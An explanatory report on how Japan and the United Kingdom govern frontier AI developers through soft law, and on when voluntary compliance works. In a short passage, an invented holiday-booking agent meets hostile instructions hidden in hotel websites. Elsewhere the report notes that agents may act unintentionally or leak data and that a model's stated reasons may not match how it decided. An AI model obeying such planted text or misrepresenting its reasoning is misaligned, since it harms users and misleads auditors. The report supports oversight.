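# Non-binding AI governance in Japan and the United Kingdom, and how far it constrains frontier developers

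## What soft law is, and how Japan and the United Kingdom came to rely on it

Soft law consists of rules or promises about conduct that carry no legal penalty if broken, such as a ministry's guideline or a pledge that a company signs at an international summit. Hard law consists of legal duties that a court or regulator can enforce, for instance with a fine. Since 2023, Japan and the United Kingdom have governed the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models mainly through soft law: guidelines, voluntary commitments, published reports, and tests that companies agree to undergo. In the same years, the European Union and some American states, including California, chose hard law.

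A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The category changes as the technology improves, which makes it hard to define in a statute. Lawmakers who wanted a fixed threshold have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. EU law presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations upward, and California and other states start at 10²⁶, according to a comparison by Japanese officials that the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly took about 2×10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. That estimate comes from *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper by the Japanese government's AI Strategy Team (AI戦略チーム) on how Japan might regulate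 AI. The team doubted that size would remain a good indicator of ability, and Japan has so far set no threshold of its own.

### A statute without penalties and a laboratory without powers

Soft and hard law are the ends of a scale, and a good deal of real policy lies between them. The AI Strategy Team described the EU as writing broad hard law and leaving the detail to technical standards. It placed the United States nearer the soft end, with voluntary commitments from the big developers and, on top of those, a reporting duty for the largest models under an executive order of October 2023. (The duty did not last. The order was gone by the end of January 2025.)

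Japan's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, is a statute, and businesses "must" cooperate with the state's measures, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). Article 16 has the state gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and give guidance or advice. But a company that ignores all this faces no penalty, so *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, by the practitioners Inoue and Kamata (2025), classes the whole Act as a soft-law instrument that creates no enforceable duties.

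They are right on the definition above, but the experts who did the preparatory work for the Act expected its legal form to have some effect. In their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the government's AI Strategy Council and AI System Study Group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) wrote that a statute without penalties can still discipline companies at home and abroad, simply by spelling out their duties.

The British case is nearly the reverse. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. The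 soft law here is the companies' agreement to let the institute test their models, not the institute itself.

Japanese officials can cite a statute when they ask a developer for information, but the developer faces no legal penalty for not answering. British testers may be able to work on the model itself, for as long as the developer keeps giving them access.

### From the summits of 2023 to the drafts of 2026

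Japan started before the United Kingdom, proposing eight non-binding principles for AI research in 2016 as host of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) traces their influence on the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted three years later. Japanese ministries then issued a series of guidelines.

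The United Kingdom set out its policy in March 2023, when the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply and proposed no new AI statute for the time being.

Both countries then turned to diplomacy. In May 2023, when Japan again held the G7 presidency, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima Process. It had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by December. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street, and later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. In November 2023 he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced the testing institute.

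Japan set up its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and published its AI Guidelines for Business in April. In May, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would handle severe risks.

Throughout this period, politicians in both countries were also considering hard law. In February 2024, a group of lawyers and a law professor working with Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party observed in a set of slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada et al., 2024), that Europe, the United States and China were all moving to regulate frontier models by law, and asked whether Japan needed to do the same. Three months later, the AI Strategy Team outlined one option, in which a statute would set the basic duties of high-impact developers and a specialist body would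 write the details with industry. In Britain, the Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but it postponed the bill once in office.

Japan did pass an AI law, but a softer one than its officials had sketched. In December 2024 an expert panel advised regulating by law only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba ordered a bill, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September.

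Barely a year later both governments were drafting binding powers. On 12 October 2026 Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of what they build (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the British government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

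In Japan, a Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October and on 18 November circulated an outline for revising the Act. One stated reason was that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, though Nihon Jiji Shimbun noted that the outline does not name them. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that by 27 November a government panel had outlined an amending bill that included penalties, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

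### The reasons the governments gave

Japanese officials have consistently given much the same three reasons for soft law. First, the country is ageing and short of workers, and hopes AI will fill part of the gap. Second, AI changes faster than statutes can be written and brought into force. Third, detailed rules about conduct may stifle innovation.

The Strategy Council and Study Group explained why speed favours guidelines over binding rules. A rule backed by penalties restricts people's rights, so it has to be precise, which makes it slow to write and hard to adjust. Guidelines can be written and changed faster. The ministries, for example, revised the AI Guidelines for Business twice in the first year after publication.

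The experts in the same report also thought Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them hold back more than it required. That may well be true of Japanese companies, but it gives no reason to expect similar caution from a developer in San Francisco.

The other main worry was slow adoption. On its page about the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Cabinet Office justifies the law on the grounds that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many of its people are anxious about the risks. Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, whose review of the Japanese case is summarised by KeAi Publishing in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, emphasise the lag. In their reading, the government was responding to what Japan stood to lose by not using AI. They also found that Japanese respondents score among the highest in international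 tests of knowledge about AI and lowest in confidence about their own understanding.

These facts don't clearly favour soft law. In a survey of 17 countries cited by the Strategy Council and Study Group, 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed, and 77% wanted AI regulated. If distrust keeps people from using AI, enforceable rules might speed up adoption. The AI Strategy Team recorded this argument in 2024, alongside the opposing argument that regulation would raise compliance costs and discourage investment. The Act of 2025 prioritised promoting AI. Wang and Yokoyama warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare events with very large consequences, and that a statute built around promotion may be hard to adapt for regulation later.

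The British reasons overlap with the Japanese ones but give more weight to business. The 2023 white paper put growth and prosperity first among its aims. It opposed early legislation on the grounds that burdensome requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to new technology. Ministers wanted companies to build and invest in Britain. The next government's priorities were much the same. Even in the statement announcing tougher measures, Narayan called AI a "driver for good growth" and promised to keep the country at the forefront of innovation.

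Another reason Britain started with a laboratory was that a government that cannot judge a model for itself has to take the developer's word. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times. Under the arrangement he set up, however, companies still decide whether to submit their models for testing.

### Developers beyond both countries' reach

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. The largest data centres for training models are also mostly in the United States and China. Neither the Japanese nor the British government can order an inspection of those sites, as it could for a domestic chemical plant.

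The dependence is clear in Japan, where foreign companies supply much of the generative AI in use. In November 2026, the Cabinet Office working group took evidence from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions), Google, and the Japanese arms of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Strategy Team had already noted doubts that a state could do enough in cyberspace to make an unwilling foreign developer comply. The Strategy Council and Study Group replied that exempting foreign developers would be worse, because the burden would then fall on domestic firms alone. They suggested working through a developer's Japanese branch or representative where it has one.

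Britain has the same dependence when it comes to access to models. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Britain has no guarantee of access to the next such model. In October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories "and the US government" to keep the institute's access to models before release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as Britain's link to American and Chinese work on more powerful agents, and as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. Because the government relies on goodwill for this access, it has a motive not to threaten those who provide it.

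Location only partly explains the choice of soft law. The EU also has few frontier developers, yet it attached its duties to the sale of models in its market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Japan and the United Kingdom could have done the same, and their 2026 drafts take that approach. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British clause would reach AI companies anywhere in the world. The Japanese outline covers foreign services with a certain amount of use in Japan. But hard law was riskier for these two countries than for the EU. Each is a smaller market, so a developer loses less by leaving, and a government that is trying to get its people to use more AI would hurt that policy by shutting out a leading service.

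### Four questions for any instrument

Whether an instrument constrains a developer depends on more than its legal form. Four questions sort the cases better:

1. **Does it ask for something specific?** A developer can satisfy a call to "take safety seriously" with almost any conduct. A promise to publish a named document by a given date leaves much less room.
2. **Can outsiders see whether it was done?** The outsiders may be officials, independent researchers or the public. A test whose results stay between the tester and the company is visible to very few of them.
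3. **Does anyone respond if it was not?** The response need not come from a court. A ministry can publish the company's name, or a customer can go elsewhere.
4. **Does that response cost the developer more than compliance?** This is a hard test for soft law, but hard law can fail it too. The state laws in the Japanese comparison, California's among them, set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion.

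## Why a company might follow a rule it cannot be punished for breaking

A company that breaks soft law pays no fine, but it may lose customers, staff or a government's goodwill. It may also gain something by complying. Most research on these incentives concerns older industries, such as chemicals and food.

Reputation matters most where the public can't tell companies apart. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt, as King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A rival's accident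 could harm a frontier developer's reputation in the same way. The developer also competes for a small number of researchers, some of whom will not work for a company they consider reckless.

Governments are also customers, and can buy from companies that cooperate. According to Upham's *Privatized Regulation* (1996), when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was trying to restrain steel production, it made sure that only mills meeting its conditions on prices and investment could supply steel for foreign aid. A ministry could similarly reserve software contracts for companies that follow its AI guidelines. It may also have expertise to offer. For example, few people outside government can tell a developer whether its model's advice on nerve agents would work.

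After an accident, a company that has followed a recognised code can tell a court that it took the care its industry considers normal. King and Lenox describe membership of Responsible Care as a kind of insurance for this reason. But if the company published a promise and then ignored it, a claimant can quote that promise against it.

Complying with a rule can sometimes improve a company's product. Members of Responsible Care shared methods of cutting waste at workshops. Similarly, a developer that submits a model for testing may learn of a flaw before its customers do.

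Finally, companies may hope that good behaviour will forestall legislation. *Success and Failure of the Voluntary Action Plan* (Lu, Sugino and colleagues, 2021) reports that Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, adopted a voluntary climate plan in 1997 to avoid environmental regulation. This incentive is weakened because a company that behaves well to prevent a law also protects competitors that behave badly. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Each company therefore has a reason to leave the effort to others. That temptation is smaller in an industry with few companies, such as frontier AI, because each company's conduct visibly affects the outcome.

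### When compliance pays

A simple condition puts these incentives together. A company complies when

*c ≤ b + p × s*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, including any delay, and *b* is the private benefit of complying, such as useful feedback. *p* is the probability that someone notices a breach, and *s* is what the company loses if they do.

Suppose a developer has promised to let a government institute test each new model for two weeks before release. (The figures here are invented.) Waiting costs $20 million a week in lost profit, so *c* is $40 million. The testers would find faults that would cost $10 million to repair later, so *b* is $10 million. If the developer skips the tests, there is a one-in-five chance that people find out, in which case it loses $100 million as customers and staff leave. The right-hand side is 10 + 0.2 × 100, or $30 million, which is less than *c*, so the developer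 releases the model without the institute's tests.

Suppose the institute publishes the date it received each model. A breach becomes much easier to notice, so *p* rises to 0.8. Competition works in the other direction. If a rival is about to release a similar model, customers may switch during the two weeks and never come back, which raises *c*.

| Situation | *c* ($ million) | *p* | *b + p × s* ($ million) | What the developer does |
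|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks, no close rival | 40 | 0.2 | 30 | Releases untested |
| Institute publishes dates, no close rival | 40 | 0.8 | 90 | Waits |
| Institute publishes dates, close rival | 80 | 0.8 | 90 | Waits |
| Institute publishes dates, rival about to take the market | 120 | 0.8 | 90 | Releases untested |

In the last case, better verification would not be enough to make the company follow the rule, because the right-hand side would reach only $110 million even if outsiders were certain to notice a breach. A government would have to raise *s*, for instance with a fine like the one Japan proposed in November 2026, or make the rival wait too, which would bring *c* back down. This is why companies sometimes ask for regulation. In England, some food companies told the press that they preferred regulation to a voluntary scheme because it would stop competitors from free riding,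 as Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) report in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*.

The condition includes only financial motives, but some managers also have convictions. King and Lenox cite scholars who think a code can change what managers value. If those scholars are right, *b* grows over time.

The larger, deliberate omission from the formula is harm to other people, which counts only where it also hurts the company. If an untested model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the developer counts the lawsuit and the bad publicity but not the harm to patients. King and Lenox make a similar point about the chemical industry, which in their view organised to protect its shared reputation rather than the air and water. An industry association with that aim can serve its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution.

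### Who joins, and what they would have done anyway

A high rate of compliance doesn't show that a voluntary rule changed anything, because a company would have acted anyway if *c* is below *b*. If *c* exceeds the whole right-hand side, the company breaks the rule. The rule changes what the company does only when *c* is between *b* and the whole right-hand side, an effect researchers call additionality.

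The effect of a voluntary scheme on companies' behaviour is hard to measure because the companies that join differ from those that stay out. Careful companies may join because they would have to change little, or careless ones because they want to deflect criticism. Any difference in behaviour between the two groups may therefore reflect which companies joined rather than what the scheme changed.

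Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large and well-known companies. King and Lenox could establish this because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

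Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industry. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the estimate still showed slower improvement but was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little variation to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were compared with non-members. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

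The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members began to improve faster once Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. An evaluator who looked only at falling emissions could easily have declared the programme a success.

The code's design helps explain the result. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions level. Companies graded themselves, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In terms of the condition, both *p* and *s* were close to zero. The industry later tightened the programme and by 2002 had added mandatory security measures with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted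 in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Keidanren's climate plan looks more successful at first. Its common target was to keep average emissions in 2008–2012 at the 1990 level. In fiscal year 2011, the 34 participating manufacturing and energy industries emitted 10.1% less carbon dioxide than in 1990, according to Japan for Sustainability's *Japan Business Federation Releases 2012 Follow-Up Report on Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* (2013). Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues (2015), of a Japanese environmental technology research institute, credit the plan with an important contribution to meeting Japan's Kyoto Protocol target.

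But emissions also fall when factories close or move abroad. Lu and colleagues divided the Japanese economy into 197 sectors and separated three causes of changes in emissions: total output, the mix of industries, and emissions per unit of output. Only the last can show that production became cleaner. Between 1990 and 2011, changes in emissions per unit of output reduced emissions in about 40% of the sectors that took part in the plan, while the changing mix of industries reduced them in about 70%.

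This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the plan's effect. The period starts seven years too early, and in manufacturing as a whole, production became dirtier before 2000 and cleaner afterwards. Lu and colleagues also don't separate the plan from other causes of cleaner production, such as energy prices or new technology.

Government councils and an outside committee reviewed progress every year (Hasegawa 2014), so breaches were fairly easy to see. The promises were weaker than the monitoring. Each industry chose its own measure of success, and the federation gave the government no commitment to meet the target, as Kiko Network's *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* complained.

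Lu and colleagues also found that sectors dominated by a few companies tended to do better. They think public pressure affects each company more when there are fewer of them. That would be encouraging for frontier AI, but the pattern explains only about 12% of the variation between sectors and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The best evidence on whether voluntary pledges lead companies to do things they would not have done anyway comes from England. The Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011 invited companies and other organisations to make pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, expected "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", and 776 organisations eventually signed up. Academic evaluators then used the signatories' plans and progress reports to assess which actions the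 deal was likely to have prompted. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method for the exercise pledges.

The evaluators judged that the deal had prompted 26% of actions on food, 15% on exercise, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. Most of the rest appeared to have been under way already. The evaluators relied on documents of uneven quality and had no baseline from before the deal, but interviews with participants support their judgements. One participant said, "The pledges we took were ones we were already delivering."

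Companies had also largely designed the deal. Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw it and 11 of the 15 in the alcohol network. Signatories mostly chose to inform customers about healthy choices. They avoided pledges on prices or marketing, which would have been more effective and reduced their sales.

An earlier British scheme to cut salt in food was also voluntary, but it gave companies less freedom to set and check their own targets. Average salt intake in England was falling between 2003 and 2010. The Responsibility Deal loosened those controls, and several large companies did not join its 2012 salt pledge, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*. A modelling study linked the looser approach to 9,900 cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of cancer, Wighton reports in *Salt rules linked to 9900 cases of cardiovascular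 disease*.

An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre doubted the link with stomach cancer and thought progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. The first scheme may also have already made the easy reductions. Even so, the comparison suggests that soft law can work better when companies have less say over their own targets and monitoring.

None of these studies concerns AI, and AI would be harder to study. King and Lenox could measure emissions in pounds, using data that the law required factories to report, and they thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of how dangerous each AI model is.

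### Why Japanese companies listened to ministries

Japanese officials have long relied on requests that companies have no legal duty to follow. The practice, called administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), became well known in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines it. Nakagawa (1998), in *Administrative Guidance*, reduces the definition to two elements: the request creates no legal rights or duties, and its subject falls within the agency's field of responsibility. No statute has to authorise the particular policy behind the request.

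Companies often complied because the ministry, or another ministry willing to help it, controlled something else they needed. Upham describes how Taiji Satō, who owned the petrol station chain Lions Oil, announced in December 1984 that he would import 3,000 kilolitres of petrol from Singapore and sell it 10% below the going price. MITI objected, but the law required him only to notify it, and the tanker arrived. Then his bank withdrew its credit, and he could not pay the customs duties due three days later. The finance ministry had apparently advised banks not to lend to companies that defied national policy. Satō went to MITI and signed a promise never to import petrol again.

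Tokyo Steel, which made steel from scrap, resisted similar pressure for about thirty years. It had no debt, used the newest technology, and had allies in politics and the construction industry. Its owners were willing to forgo the safe profits of a cartel. Upham thinks that those profits explain much of the cooperation elsewhere, and that guidance worked best where it helped companies divide up a market, because obeying made them richer (in the condition, *b* was large).

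Japanese courts have limited how much officials can pressure companies to follow guidance. In 1985 the Supreme Court let officials delay a permit while they urged a developer to settle with its neighbours, but only until the developer clearly and sincerely refused. In 1993 it ruled against the city of Musashino, near Tokyo, which had asked builders for money towards public facilities and withheld water from those who would not cooperate. The court held that contributions under guidance had to be truly voluntary.

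A foreign AI developer is more like Tokyo Steel than Lions Oil, because it does not rely on a Japanese bank for credit and needs no AI licence to sell its services in Japan. But foreign companies can still be open to pressure. The Singaporean supplier refused Satō a second contract because it had a profitable business selling naphtha, another oil product, to Japan. A ministry today might likewise have some influence over a developer that wanted government contracts. It might also work through the developer's Japanese customers, such as banks, which still have to keep on good terms with their regulators.

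Guidance had stopped Satō, but it might not stop the next importer, who could borrow from a foreign bank. Preventing that would have meant openly pressing foreign companies and governments. In December 1985 the Diet passed a law that banned petrol imports without a permit. The Japanese government's November 2026 plan to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act is a similar step.

### What governments gain by asking

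Governments have good reasons to try soft law first, including speed. During the oil shock of 1973, Japan's MITI gave oil companies informal directions on prices and production without waiting for a statute. The Supreme Court later accepted that following such directions could excuse what would otherwise be an illegal cartel, though only in an emergency that no existing law could deal with. Governments might similarly need to act within days if an AI model proved unexpectedly able to break into computers.

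Guidelines are also easier to revise than statutes, as Japanese officials have argued. This matters particularly for testing, because a sensible method of measuring what a frontier model can do may become useless within a year, and a statute that prescribed it would oblige companies to keep using it.

Soft law may also give officials better information. The chapter on adverse decisions in Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) provides for hearings and opportunities to explain. These safeguards protect companies, but they also turn a request for information into a dispute. A company that is ordered to answer has reason to have its lawyers argue over what the order covers and which documents are trade secrets. If the request is informal, its engineers may answer in an afternoon and mention problems the official did not know to ask about. Nakagawa notes that Japanese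 agencies often skip formal proceedings when a suspected violator agrees to follow their advice, which saves both sides money.

The same informality has drawbacks. A company that answers voluntarily can decide what to leave out. Outsiders may never learn what the official and the company agreed, and Upham found that Japanese consumers had almost no legal way to challenge such arrangements.

Governments can keep some of these advantages while holding legal powers in reserve. American nuclear operators run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that found it highly effective at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise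 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King similarly concludes that effective voluntary programmes have impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation.

But regulation had also reduced competition between the nuclear operators, so a plant that paused for safety did not lose its customers to a rival. Frontier AI has similarly few companies, but they compete fiercely, so a two-week delay can hurt them much more.

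## Japan's guidelines for business and the idea of agile governance

Japanese officials favour guidelines partly because they are quick to revise. That preference is based on a theory called agile governance, in which the state sets goals, companies choose how to meet them, and both keep revising their decisions. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed the theory in three reports between July 2020 and August 2022, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. The last, *Agile Governance Update* (METI, 2022), sets out the process in detail.

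METI's main examples are self-driving cars, delivery drones and flying cars. It assumes that nobody can write good rules for such technology in advance, or settle beforehand who is responsible, so society has to "tolerate failures" and learn from them. Tolerating failures is easier to accept for a delivery drone than for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. METI did think detailed regulation might be appropriate where the risk of an accident is extremely high, as at a nuclear power plant.

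### The cycle, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that plans and books holidays. (The example is invented, but a similar product appears in the guidelines of 2026.) Under METI's model it would go through six steps:

1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** The company works out whom the agent affects, such as travellers, hotels and card issuers, and what could go wrong. The agent might book the wrong flight or leak a passport number.
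2. **Set goals.** It weighs the benefits against the harms and decides what it has to achieve, for instance that the agent never spends money without the traveller's consent.
3. **Design the system.** METI includes technology, rules and organisation in this word. The company might add a confirmation screen, rewrite its terms of service and appoint a complaints team.
4. **Operate it.** While the agent is in use, the company tells outsiders what its goals are and how it is pursuing them.
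5. **Evaluate.** If travellers still report bookings they never approved, the company goes back to step 3 and improves the design.
6. **Revise the goals themselves.** Criminals may start hiding instructions to the agent in hotel websites. The company then needs a goal it had not thought of, such as making the agent ignore commands from strangers.

Steps 3 to 5 form an inner loop, which METI equates with the standard management routine "plan, do, check, act". In the more distinctive outer loop, which runs through step 6, METI wants companies and governments to keep asking whether they are still pursuing the right goals.

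It also proposes that they exchange roles to some extent. Companies should move from "rule-taker to rule-maker", because they know more about the technology, and the government should become a facilitator. Customers and communities would judge the results.

Agile governance does not require soft law. In METI's own example, regulations set the goals and companies choose the methods. A legislature could follow that model by making a safety goal binding on frontier developers and letting them choose the tests. But in its 2024 paper, the AI Strategy Team cited agile governance as a reason to rely mainly on soft law for AI. Japan's AI guidelines therefore let companies choose their methods without binding them to a goal.

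### What the guidelines ask, and of whom

Japan had three sets of AI guidelines by 2022, according to a timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by METI official Yusuke Iino (飯野, 2024). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) issued guidelines on developing AI in 2017 and on using it in 2019, and METI issued guidelines on corporate governance in 2022. In April 2024 the two ministries merged all three into version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business, which they called a "living document". They made minor updates that November, then published version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

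The main text covers why companies should govern AI and what they should do. An appendix covers how, with checklists and worksheets.

The guidelines divide businesses into three roles, which the ministries define in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), their overview of the current version. A developer builds AI systems, a provider puts them into a product or service for others, and a user uses AI in its own business. These roles do not cover private individuals or companies that only supply data.

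One company can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and sells ChatGPT, so it is both a developer and a provider. The ministries' list of changes for version 1.2 settles some boundary cases. Developers are responsible for training a model further to align it with human intentions, and providers are responsible for setting guardrails in the finished product. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells a service based on it has both roles.

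Ten common principles apply to all three roles. Companies should act on seven themselves: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries hope that companies will work with the rest of society on the other three: education, fair competition and innovation.

The wording of the guidelines gives companies a lot of discretion. Companies should take security measures that are reasonable given the technology of the time, and should provide appropriate information "within a reasonable scope" for transparency. The ministries add that companies should proceed voluntarily, taking into account the level of risk and their own resources.

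For the most advanced systems, the ministries refer developers to the Hiroshima code of conduct. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025), the overview of the previous version, headed the relevant part of the appendix "matters to be observed" in developing advanced AI. In version 1.2, the heading is the title of the Hiroshima code. This makes clear that Japan's extra expectations of frontier developers are the G7's, though the change looks editorial. Japan sets no threshold of its own, so each developer judges for itself whether its model counts as advanced.

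The main addition in version 1.2 is guidance on AI agents. The ministries' draft of 12 March defined an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve particular goals. The ministries warned that agents may do things nobody intended, give attackers more ways in, and send internal data to outside systems. They said providers should restrict the tools an agent can reach, give it only the permissions it needs, and build in points where a person decides. They also said users should regularly check what their agents have done.

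The ministries also warn developers that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing plausible reasons rather than describing how it actually reached the decision. An auditor who relied on an agent's explanation of its decisions could therefore be badly misled.

Version 1.2 has much less on "agentic AI", by which the ministries mean several agents working together. They planned only a footnote and a remark that the risks might be greater, and postponed defining the term to a later year.

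### Following one test through the guidelines

Japan's guidelines cover testing before a model's release. Developers should consider the model's possible effects as far as possible before anyone uses it, and it should perform acceptably even in unexpected conditions. Under the Hiroshima text, developers should also identify, evaluate and reduce risks before they put an advanced system on the market.

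The table lists these requests and who might read the results. The last column is an inference, because the ministries do not name an inspector in their overview.

| What the developer should do | Record it would leave | Who would probably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks before release | Test results, in any form the developer likes | Its own staff and any testers it invites |
| Keep working records for later verification | Logs of development and testing | Its own staff |
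| Document data collection, labelling and algorithms | An internal file | Its own staff |
| Explain foreseeable risks and countermeasures | A summary for those affected | Business customers, perhaps the public |

The developer chooses the tests, the pass mark and the testers, so it could spend a single afternoon testing for biological risks and still claim to have taken "appropriate measures". It does not have to send anything to a ministry or wait for an answer. Japan AISI publishes guides to evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which the appendix refers to, but these are also non-binding.

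The most likely outside reader is a business customer. A Japanese bank that builds a service on the model becomes a provider, and the developer should tell it about known risks. If the bank knows what to ask, it can refuse to buy when the answers are poor. But when the developer sells its own chatbot directly to the public, it is also the provider, so the explanation stays inside the company.

The government deliberately chose to rely on self-assessment. In their 2025 interim report, the Strategy Council and Study Group wrote that developers, providers and users should generally evaluate risks themselves, with experts from inside or outside the company. They saw third-party certification as a possibility for later. They also wanted companies to share only necessary information, since research often involves trade secrets.

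### The rule for when to legislate

The same report sets out the government's rule for choosing between soft and hard law. The state should respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect their voluntary efforts to deal with the problem. Even then, it should try existing laws first. Any new rule should protect only the rights and interests that need it, draw a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, and impose only costs that start-ups can bear.

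This is a reasonable presumption, but someone has to decide that voluntary effort has failed, and the report does not say who or on what evidence. Officials would need to know what companies are doing, and under soft law they learn much of that from the companies. The experts partly recognised this difficulty and recommended a legal basis for government inquiries, because these could not work without companies' cooperation. Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act provided that basis.

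A table in the report shows the limits of relying on existing laws. It lists 14 kinds of AI risk and the main laws that apply to each. It lists the Penal Code for deepfake fraud. It lists the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures, which deals more with public policy than with developers' duties, for cases where a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and takes their own life. The last risk is people losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a human, and the table gives the applicable law as "none".

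The experts did not propose a law to fill that gap. They left the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction for the responsible ministries to consider further. Under the experts' own rule, leaving loss of control to soft law would make sense if developers could be expected to prevent it voluntarily, but the report contains no argument that they could.

### Evidence of use

The best evidence that companies use the guidelines comes from two government surveys. In October 2024, six months after version 1.0 of the guidelines came out, the communications ministry received 80 replies from 70 companies. It published the results in *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). Of the respondents, 79% knew of the guidelines and 40% had used them in their work. Only 9% had used the checklists or worksheets, and almost half did not know these existed.

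The ministry's survey a year later drew 120 replies from 112 companies. Awareness was almost unchanged at 81%, and use had risen to 46%. The share that reported circulating or applying the guidelines company-wide grew more, from 19% to 35%.

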